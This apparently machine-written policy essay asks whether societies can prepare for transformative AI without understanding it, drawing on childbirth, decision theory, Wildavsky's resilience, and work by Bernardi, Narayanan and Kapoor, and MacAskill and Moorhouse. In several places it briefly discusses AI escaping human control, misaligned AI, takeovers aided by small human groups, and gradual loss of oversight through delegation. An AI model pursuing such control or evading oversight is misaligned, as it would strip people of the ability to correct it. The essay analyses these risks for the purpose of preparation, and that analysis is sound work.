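# Whether Humanity Can Prepare for Transformative AI Without Understanding It First

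## The difference between understanding an event and being ready for it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Its effects are hard to predict, and researchers disagree about whether societies can prepare for it anyway. Childbirth is a small, familiar example of the same problem.

A woman expecting her first child cannot know what labour will be like, how long it will last or how she will bear it. She can still learn ways of breathing and moving that ease the pain, pack a bag, choose a hospital and find out how to get there at night. She can also agree with her partner and midwife on who will make which decisions if she becomes too exhausted to make them herself. She will be better off for having done these things however the labour goes.

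For policy purposes, understanding an event means knowing in advance what its effects will be, how they will come about and how likely they are. Preparedness means having the tools, practised routines, authority and reserves to respond well, whether or not anyone foresaw the event. The packed bag is a reserve, the breathing is a practised routine, and the conversation with the partner settles who has authority. So the woman has some preparedness. It is harder to tell whether she has it without understanding, and much of what we can learn about AI from childbirth depends on the answer.

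### What a first-time parent cannot know

The philosopher L. A. Paul has given the best-known account of events that people cannot understand without experiencing them. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person who gets one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Friends who have already done it love it, but they cannot explain it to someone who is still human. Anyone who accepts will learn something they could not have learned any other way, which makes the experience *epistemically* transformative. They may also come to care about different things, which makes it *personally* transformative. An experience can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative, as when a person tastes Vegemite for the first time and learns what it tastes like but still cares about the same things.

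*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people. The epistemic half of the argument rests on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which no lecture could have taught her. Paul says a childless person is in Mary's position, because babysitting and hearing other parents' stories can't teach her what having her own child is like.

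This matters because of how people are supposed to make big decisions. On the standard account, a person lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

EV(A) = Σ p(o | A) × v(o)

Here p(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the person does A, and v(o) is how good that outcome would be. The rational choice is the act with the highest sum of p(o | A) × v(o) over all outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* works through a bet of 100 dollars with an even chance of winning 105. Its expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or 2.50 dollars. Not betting has an expected value of zero, so betting is the rational choice under this rule.

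Most worries about the future concern p, the probability of an outcome, but Paul's concerns v, its value. If the value of parenthood to a person depends on what it is like, and she cannot know what it is like, then she cannot assign it even a rough number. The usual fallback rules do not help her. Maximin, for example, is a rule for people who have no probabilities, and it means choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow it by ordering the steak, but a visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, cannot use it to decide whether to try some, because she has no idea how bad the worst outcome would taste.

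Personal transformation adds a different problem. Even if the missing values could be found, they would be the values of the person who is choosing, and the experience may change them. Someone who gives little thought to sleep may value it above most things once she has a screaming infant in the house. The formula takes only one v, so she would have to decide whether it should reflect what she cares about now or what she will care about afterwards.

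*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015), an objection published alongside Paul's paper, accepts that nobody can know beforehand what such an experience is like but denies that anyone needs to. One of its examples is labour. People who have never been through a long labour do not know what it is like, but they can still judge that it is unpleasant. Another example is an imaginary fairground closet. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of customers who have gone in greatly valued whatever happened inside. A newcomer has excellent reason to go in, although she could not describe what awaits her. If half of the people who try a fruit like it and half find it nauseating, someone who has never tried it should put her own chance of liking it at 50 per cent and decide according to her tolerance for risk. Such estimates can come from testimony, from watching what other people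 do, and from any experience that partly resembles the new one.

Paul later gave some ground when other critics made a similar point. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) accepts that expert advice can supply the missing value, but not a grasp of the life in question. The advice also comes from people whom the experience has already changed. Vampires are happy to be vampires, but people who have had a frontal lobotomy also seem content, and nobody takes their contentment as a reason to have one.

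When a person is preparing rather than deciding whether to go ahead, the objection seems to me to require only what Paul concedes.

A woman expecting her first child can prepare for a long labour without knowing what it feels like, because women who have been through one can tell her to pack water and a phone charger. Paul's argument is about choosing whether to have a child, and a woman eight months pregnant has already made that choice. Much of the choice about whether to go ahead with transformative AI is still open, so the argument applies more strongly to AI than to preparing for labour.

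### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle's older distinction between *knowing that* and *knowing how* bears more directly on preparation. Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, drew it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as the fact that contractions come closer together as labour advances, while knowing how is skill, such as the ability to breathe steadily through one.

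Ryle argued that people must be able to act intelligently, at least sometimes, without first thinking of the right facts and then applying them. Thinking of facts is itself something people do well or badly, at the right moment or too late. If doing anything well required considering the right facts first, then considering those facts well would require considering further facts, and nobody could ever start.

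Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of moving, that it is a way to swim. Preparation does not depend on who is right, since either way a midwife can know how to free a baby's stuck shoulder without knowing which birth will require it.

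Still, she learned the manoeuvre because shoulders had got stuck before. People build skill by practising on cases like the one they will face, and it is unclear what anyone should practise for a case without precedent.

### From one parent to a whole society

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared his definition with three others and found all of them somewhat vague, but the comparison with those revolutions at least indicates the scale of change. Electricity changed daily life enormously, but on their reading it did not by itself alter the nature of civilisation as farming did. They also argue that every transformative change is *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group could undo it even with the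 will, knowledge and resources to try.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that brings rapid, radical change to nearly every sector and has capabilities whose effects are hard to anticipate in detail. His definition assumes that foresight is limited. Karnofsky's definition leaves open how much people can foresee, so it is better for asking whether foresight is necessary.

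Some of the parent's preparations carry over easily to a society. Before a crisis, a government can settle who has the power to order what, hold money and supplies in reserve, and make sure that the people who will have to work together have met. Like the packed bag, these measures are useful across many outcomes.

The comparison breaks down because the parent, who does not know what labour is like, relies on preparations made by people who understand it. Midwives have attended many births, obstetricians know what goes wrong and roughly how often, and the hospital has an operating theatre because earlier births showed the need for one. Childbirth therefore shows that one person can be ready for an event without understanding it when others understand it for her. Humanity has no such help, because no earlier society has been through transformative AI.

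The same gap weakens the objection to Paul. Nobody has lived through transformative AI, so of the sources of evidence that Dougherty and colleagues list, testimony and the behaviour of others are unavailable, and only partial resemblance remains. The closest resemblances are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are only two cases, and the industrial revolution in Britain took about a century. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the industrial revolution as a phase transition after which the old parameters no longer held. If he is right, a careful student of the centuries before 1750 would have learned rather little about 1850.

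Even plentiful testimony can mislead someone who does not know which group she belongs to. In an example included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of the people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural cannot take 50 per cent as her own odds of finding birth miraculous. A society that looks to past upheavals for guidance is worse off, since it does not know what the relevant groups are.

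Expectant parents can rely on a hospital that the birth won't change, but transformative AI would change the ministries, courts and companies that have to respond to it. It might also change the standards by which people judge the result, which would be personal transformation on the scale of a society. Lazar points out that existing moral and political theories assume people of roughly equal abilities who depend on one another and can hurt one another, and he expects transformative AI to undermine those assumptions.

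A society may face an easier decision than a prospective parent in one respect. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that a person facing a change like parenthood should add up the preferences of her past, present and future selves, much as a vote adds up the preferences of different people. Paul replies that this treats one's future self as a stranger. But many of the people who live after an AI transition will be different people from those deciding now. Weighing their interests against those of people alive today is a familiar political task, though governments don't do it well.

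Lazar comes close to applying the distinction between understanding and readiness directly to AI, and is more hopeful than the comparison with childbirth would suggest. The essay asks whether people can now write the philosophical equivalent of standard operating procedures, guidance that others could adapt and use at short notice once they know more. Lazar thinks they can, because transformative AI, if it arrives within a decade or so, will probably have an architecture similar to that of today's systems, and the world it arrives in will probably resemble today's. Lazar accepts that if either expectation is wrong, this advance work is neither feasible nor urgent.

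The expectation about architecture is easier to accept than the one about the world, since the leading companies are extending systems that researchers can already study. AI will presumably change society a good deal before it becomes transformative, so institutions that work differently may have to use procedures written for today's.

Think Therefore AI's *You're Asking the Wrong Question About AI and Your Job* uses Paul to draw a similar distinction for individual workers, between preparing for work that AI has changed and predicting what that work will be. The post also takes up a point from Elizabeth Barnes's review of Paul's book, that a person can reasonably refuse an experience she has never had if she objects to becoming the sort of person it would make her. Refusing an experience may therefore require less understanding than accepting it.

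### Four states of knowledge

"We don't understand it" can describe several different situations, and they leave different amounts of room for preparation.

The mildest gap in understanding is *known odds*. A firm that has run the same document-sorting model on a million similar files knows how often the model makes mistakes. It cannot predict which file will go wrong next, but it can budget for the errors or insure against them. Much of obstetrics also works with known odds and unpredictable individual cases.

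The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished measurable risk of this kind from uncertainty proper, here called *unknown odds*, in which people can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for their probabilities. In April 2025 Lazar described three futures for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. The agents might stall for years because they were too unreliable, come to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or surpass human performance in every dimension. Lazar thought one could make a case for almost any distribution of probabilities among the three. A prediction of a long stall has since become hard to defend, which shows that odds can become clearer while people are still preparing.

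*Deep uncertainty* exists when people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. The dispute over whether AI will transform society at all is an example. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and traces their disagreement to questions that technical knowledge does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited researchers, attributed his worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed". Two people who disagree in this way can each see the same test results as confirming their view.

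There are also *outcomes nobody has thought of*, which a list can include only as a general category, without examples. The essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* lists futures that a parent finds hard to imagine, including mass death, general chaos and a utopia of plenty, and ends with "some other weird outcome I haven't imagined". No one can write a plan for that last outcome, so any protection against it has to come from something people built for another reason, or for no particular reason.

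Transformative AI involves all four states at once, in different parts of the problem, and they are easy to confuse. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems that advise people and groups on life-changing choices can cause this confusion, because a score or a probability can make a future look settled when its meaning will depend on living through it. Forecasts about AI itself can mislead in the same way. "A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" is a different kind of number from the document sorter's error rate, though the two look alike.

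### Ready for what, and how ready

Whether humanity can prepare for transformative AI without understanding it depends on what the preparation is for and how ready humanity needs to be. An expectant mother needs far less foresight to save money for whatever happens than to prepare for a caesarean in particular. Being ready could mean being able to survive the event, recover from it, or come through it well.

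Thorough preparation does not make up for preparing for the wrong thing. *Raising children on the eve of AI* compares today's parents to people training children as blacksmiths or shoemakers in 1750, before factories arrived. Those children could have learned their trade superbly and still been unprepared for the changes ahead. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* recommends a more general kind of preparation, which is to build the institutional capacity to navigate change. Its author cannot picture the world that very advanced AI might produce within fifty years and admits that no one knows exactly how to prepare for it.

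Four views about AI follow from different answers to these questions:

- **Build general capacity first.** Societies should strengthen their resilience, the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, because it is useful even against shocks that nobody foresaw.
- **Prepare now on partial foresight.** Some dangers are already clear enough to justify specific measures, even though the whole picture is not.
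- **Wait for evidence, with triggers agreed beforehand.** Since acting early risks entrenching poor measures and waiting for proof risks harm that no one can then prevent, governments and companies should commit now to what they will do if stated signs of danger appear.
- **Do not proceed without understanding.** Some mistakes with transformative AI would leave nobody in a position to correct them, so its developers should not build it until they know what it will do.

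## The case for building general capacity first

People are bad at predicting which dangers will turn out to be real, and a society that spends heavily on the dangers it has imagined may have little left for the one that occurs. Advocates of building general capacity first conclude that a society should keep money and skilled people in reserve and remain able to change its plans.

### Anticipation and resilience

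The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this argument its standard form in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them, as when a government bans the sale of a risky drug. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, such as a drug industry's ability to develop medicines for new diseases.

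Forbes ASAP's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (1997) illustrates the difference by comparing Boston's winters with California's earthquakes. Bostonians know winter is coming, so they buy boots and build snow days into the school year. Californians can't predict when or where the next earthquake will strike, so they must rely on general coping skills and on one another. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Californians know what an earthquake is and can bolt their bookcases to the wall. They don't know the date, but that is a much smaller gap in knowledge than not having thought of the outcome at all.

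Wildavsky thought modern societies had devoted too much effort to anticipation. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay that reads his book alongside Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, explains his reasoning. Nobody can tell in advance which of the many hypothesised dangers are real, and each wrong guess uses up resources and adds rules that make it harder to cope with other dangers. Wildavsky emphasised what he called general resources, the surplus that lets a society absorb a shock and try several responses to it. His evidence included a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles that killed few people and a slightly weaker one the following year in Managua, Nicaragua, that killed thousands. But wealth also pays for earthquake building codes, which are a form of anticipation, so the comparison is better evidence for the benefits of wealth than for those of resilience.

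Wildavsky also drew on the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who introduced the concept of resilience to ecology in 1973. Holling found that populations in harsh, variable climates absorbed extreme conditions better than populations in stable ones, and Wildavsky inferred that a society that keeps everything steady may lose its ability to cope with change.

Learning from mistakes was central to the theory. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* defending his view that trying to eliminate risk is itself risky. He argued that if people need a guarantee that nothing will go wrong before they try something, they can do nothing new, and they stop making the small errors that teach them to avoid larger ones. He thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement.

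But he thought relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, so he would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealt with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant using several sources. Solar power might fail if the climate changed, and nuclear power might prove too dangerous, but a country with both could lose one and carry on. The right balance also depended on how far people trusted later generations to choose wisely, since people who trusted them more had less to prevent on their behalf.

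A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner's *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) had argued that people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" when a slight error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe. Together, these writings support resilience when nobody can tell which dangers are real and people can survive their mistakes, and anticipation when a danger is clearly likely or would be impossible to recover from.

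Transformative AI seems to meet both sets of conditions. There are many hypothesised dangers and nobody knows which are real, which favours resilience. But some of them, such as AI systems acting outside human control with no clear way of regaining it, would be impossible to recover from. Wildavsky's theory alone therefore can't settle how much a society should put into general capacity, though it does give a reason to put in something.

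The evidence behind the theory is also thin. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) write in *The Rise of Resilience* that Wildavsky's book earned much praise but inspired little empirical work. They reserve "resilience" for coping with disturbances outside the range a society regards as normal and expected. They think societies should prepare even for contingencies nobody can imagine, though they admit this sounds impossible. In support, they note that city fires and smallpox epidemics once brought whole societies to a halt and no longer do. But they also describe a *vulnerability paradox*, in which people in increasingly prosperous societies may be the least prepared for a disaster. The paradox fits Holling's finding about stable environments but is hard to reconcile with Wildavsky's faith in wealth, since a rich country may have the resources to respond but few people who have ever had to use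 them.

Their main example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Forecasters had predicted the disaster, but the authorities still could not cope with it. Foresight is clearly not enough for readiness, though it may still be necessary.

### From an AI capability to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a similar strategy would involve for AI and distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. *Capability-modifying interventions* change which AI systems exist or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by restricting its release. *Adaptation* takes the systems and their spread as given and changes other parts of society so that the systems do less damage. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions to limit warming and building sea walls to limit the damage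 it does.

Bernardi and colleagues want both, but they expect capability modification to become less effective because advanced models keep getting cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. To supervise everyone who can build a model of a given ability, a government would have to watch a growing number of ever-smaller developers. Small teams can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Safeguards that do hold can block good uses too, such as when a filter meant to keep virology from bioterrorists also keeps it from students.

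The framework follows a harm through five stages. An AI capability is developed, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. Adaptation can come in before any of the last three. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less common, *defence* makes the use less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage after it has succeeded. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure. For an electricity grid, it would go like this:

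| Stage | What happens | What people can do to prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in software | Decline to build it, or train it to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes widely available | Release it in stages and cut off users who break the rules |
| Use | A terrorist group uses it to attack the grid | *Avoid:* agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers, and get better at detecting intruders |
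| Initial harm | The power goes off | *Defend:* use AI to find and patch the flaws first, and share warnings between operators |
| Impact | Patients die, businesses lose money, and countries may come into conflict | *Remedy:* give hospitals backup power, practise restarting the grid, and compensate the victims |

The first two rows are capability modification and the other three are adaptation. Avoidance can make an attack harder, as when better detection lets operators remove an intruder before any damage is done, or it can deter the attacker through a credible threat of prosecution. Attackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without AI. AI would put such an attack within reach of small groups, which may worry less about retaliation than a state does.

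The measures in the lower rows generally require less knowledge of the cause. Developers who want a model to refuse to help with an attack need some idea of what a request for help looks like. Engineers who patch the grid's control software need to know that someone may attack it. A hospital generator works equally well whether the grid failed because of terrorists, a storm or an AI system's unforeseen action. This is a good reason to think that institutions can reduce harm from risks they cannot yet describe, though Bernardi and colleagues do not make this argument. Measures this late in the chain cannot prevent all the harm, however, because the generator starts only after the power is off and does nothing for people whose homes have no heat.

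A society also has to decide which of these measures to take and revise them as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure how well they work, then return to the first step with whatever risk remains.

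For the grid, the first step might draw on tests of a model before its release, figures on who uses it and for what, and reports of attempted attacks. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on such early information when they funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. The second step is to compare responses, for example patching and backup power, by cost and by how much each would interfere with useful activity. Sometimes somebody has to invent the right response, as engineers invented the airbag. The third step can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

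The paper uses "resilience" to mean the ability to keep this cycle going. That is closer to what this report calls adaptive capacity, the part of resilience that lets institutions change their own rules and methods as they learn. A hospital can have a backup generator and still lack this capacity.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Governments have limited money and attention, so anyone arguing for general capacity also has to explain what it should take priority over. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that it should come before *nonproliferation*, which means reducing risk by limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will probably change society over decades, through the slow work of building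 products and reorganising workplaces, and that people can stay in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the chance that they are wrong. Experts disagree about AI because they hold different worldviews, and the two doubt that evidence will bring them together. They also do not think governments can avoid the disagreement by calculating expected values, because estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false.

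Most of what they call resilience is meant to pass that test. They sort the policies into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge and skill that later measures will need, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more.
- Measures that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and defences against risks already identified.
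- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as releasing models openly and spreading authority over several regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, but they would pursue the fourth cautiously and be ready to change course. This is an important concession, because only the fourth requires a government to take a view on what AI will turn into.

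They object to nonproliferation partly because they think it cannot last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost keeps falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. They also think nonproliferation makes the eventual failure worse. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product built on it, much as self-copying programs called worms spread through the world's many Windows machines in the 2000s. And if a country's safety depends on dangerous models staying in a few hands, a single theft of model weights can remove that protection. Countries that had relied on keeping the models scarce might have built few other defenses.

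They make a similar point about relying on models to refuse bad requests. A criminal planning a phishing attack, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords, may ask an AI model only for a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same request, and nothing in it shows who is asking. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the attack, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

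Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had argued that AI is abnormal because its risks emerge unexpectedly and are unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts those not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse, and it bypasses the normal process of government through emergency powers or executive orders. An intervention need not have all three to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

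By this standard, voluntary agreements to test models before release are fairly mild, while a licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone may publish would be severe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that commit themselves to nonproliferation to move towards severe measures. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI and think restrictions can delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most. A discovery that made training much cheaper could eliminate even that delay.

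They cite the history of automated bug-finding as evidence that defenders can manage without such restrictions. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see which make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. For years both kinds of tool have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone, including attackers, could download them free. But defenders could use them too, with better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of defence. They argue that if the world absorbed that change without extraordinary measures, it may be able to absorb what language models add.

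Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security caused harm. When malware first began to spread from computer to computer, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended now. That weakens the precedent, because the defenders who benefited from fuzzers had engineers to run them and fix the bugs they found. A small hospital may have no such engineers, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far to pay for that kind of help.

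The case for resilience has since come to depend less on a forecast of slow progress. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI and saw no need to plan for one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research and want to measure it, but they still think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into institutions as they are. In their view, institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, and resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

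Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but also ask whether testing could be made faster and still serve its purpose. A regulator that could answer that question for drugs would have practice in changing its own methods, which it might need for an entirely different problem.

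### Harms nobody has described

Thompson worried about dangers that even AI developers have not identified, but Kapoor and Narayanan respond mostly with well-known ones. Phishing, bioweapons and attacks on software all involve people with familiar aims doing familiar kinds of damage. A flaw found by a fuzzer is the same kind of flaw as one found by hand, and a similar patch will fix it. So the history of bug-finding tools shows that defenders can cope with much more of a harm they already understand, but it is much weaker evidence that they can cope with new kinds of harm.

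The worms are a better precedent because, according to the essay, malware that spread by itself was a new kind of threat at the time. Defenders learned to deal with it through safer browsers and operating systems, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. They learned after the damage had started, by trial and error as Wildavsky described it. This worked because software companies and their customers stayed in business despite billions of dollars in losses.

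The cycle that Bernardi and colleagues propose has the same dependence. They say that planning begins with a threat model, which describes how a given AI system might cause harm. Nobody can write one for a harm they haven't imagined. Reports of early incidents can fill the gap if people notice the harm, trace it to AI and can still act. Tracing it may be hard because, as Bernardi and colleagues warn, AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, much more so than tobacco's part in lung disease.

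Staying able to act may be harder still. In another of the paper's examples, nobody intends any harm, but companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better or more cheaply, until people can no longer oversee what it does. One suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that hurt consumers. But an agency could do this only if it had not already handed its own decisions to AI.

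Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences built against criminals and terrorists will also protect people against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. A well-defended grid, for example, is harder for both people and programs to break into. The argument is plausible for AI systems about as capable as the human attackers those defences were designed to stop. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reject it for far more capable systems, and computer security has never faced such an attacker.

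A better reply to the worry about unknown harms is that people can prepare for a danger they know little about. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) accepts that nobody can analyse resilience against a completely unknown threat. But a threat is completely unknown only if there is no information about it, which is rare. During the Black Death, the Venetians had never heard of bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading a disease and killing many people, so they quarantined incoming ships.

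Unforeseen causes also tend to do their damage in familiar ways. Much of any harm from AI would have to reach people through the things they live on, such as food, water, electricity, money, medical care and public order. These are far fewer than the possible causes of trouble, and people know a good deal about how each of them fails and how to restore it. A society that can keep them running and repair them quickly has some protection against causes it has never considered. The OECD recommends resilience for closely connected systems on similar grounds, because nobody can model all the ways trouble might spread through them. In 2008, the failures of a few financial firms looked fairly contained until they led to a financial collapse across much of the world.

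The case for general capacity is good for a wide range of unforeseen harms. It covers harms that arrive through systems people already know how to repair, and new kinds of harm that begin with a survivable example. It is weak where the harm would take away the means of responding. As *Carrying the Fire* observes, Wildavsky's trial and error assumes markets that pass on information and institutions that retain what they have learned, and the father and son in *The Road* have neither. Baum says that little could be done to make humanity resilient to an AI vastly more powerful than itself, and that reducing the probability of such a threat may be more effective. Wildavsky advised guarding against the most dangerous evils beforehand, which people can do only if they have some idea of what those evils are.

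## The case for preparing now on partial foresight

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think people already know enough about several of those evils to start guarding against them. Their paper for the research organisation Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is the fullest statement of this view. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast technological progress in which AI does the work of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one is more likely than not this century and could begin within a decade. They claim to know only roughly which problems it would raise, which would come early, and which solutions take years to put in place.

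### A century of change in ten years

To show what such speed would mean, they imagine the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in late 1928, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

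If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed and elections would still be held on schedule, so people would have less time to respond to each advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second thought experiment, in which the century takes its normal hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect something similar from AI because the research effort that AI systems can supply is growing hundreds of times faster than human research effort.

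They admit that many of the century's major challenges and ideas were "not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for someone trying hard. They also say that technologies nobody has imagined may outnumber the ones on their list of challenges. That list includes AI systems that seize control, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, dictators whose machine armies never disobey, races to claim resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

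In 1925, governments could foresee some dangerous weapons but not others. Diplomats could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered fission. But that year they signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons, which armies had hardly used. The protocol did not stop Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, from using both in China. Foresight gave governments a chance to act early, but it did not guarantee that their action would be enough.

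### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, think nearly everything on the list can wait. They argue that the only problem worth working on now is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems would no longer matter, while people could ask an aligned one to solve them.

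MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, chemists who search for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. But even if an aligned superintelligence would be clever enough to solve a problem, the problem must not arise before the superintelligence exists, the solution must be available by then, and whoever controls the superintelligence must want the problem solved.

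Some problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. AI may be able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can help anyone govern the result. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI itself, since AI systems could take over more easily with the help of people who already had power.

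Some solutions become unavailable if preparation waits. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no change. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject. Politicians and chief executives also tend to hold their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before.

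Early work can also change who gets help from superintelligence, how soon, and what kind. A ministry with strict rules on procurement and data privacy may be unable to consult an AI adviser when it most needs one. Officials may distrust advice they dislike, even when it is good. Developers are already deciding how their models should behave, including whether an adviser should flatter a politician and what it should do if a president's order seems unconstitutional. If only the heads of a few companies can consult the best systems, others will find it hard to hold them to account.

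The strength of these points against deferring depends on the order in which AI changes things. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a path on which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. On that path, it makes more sense to leave later problems to the superintelligence. On other paths, AI first transforms the economy, or the way people find information and make decisions, so society faces many of the problems before there is a superintelligence to hand them to. Forethought thinks the sudden path gets too much attention, partly because a world that stays recognisable until the last moment is easier to picture.

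### A fifth of everything, or a one-in-five chance of it

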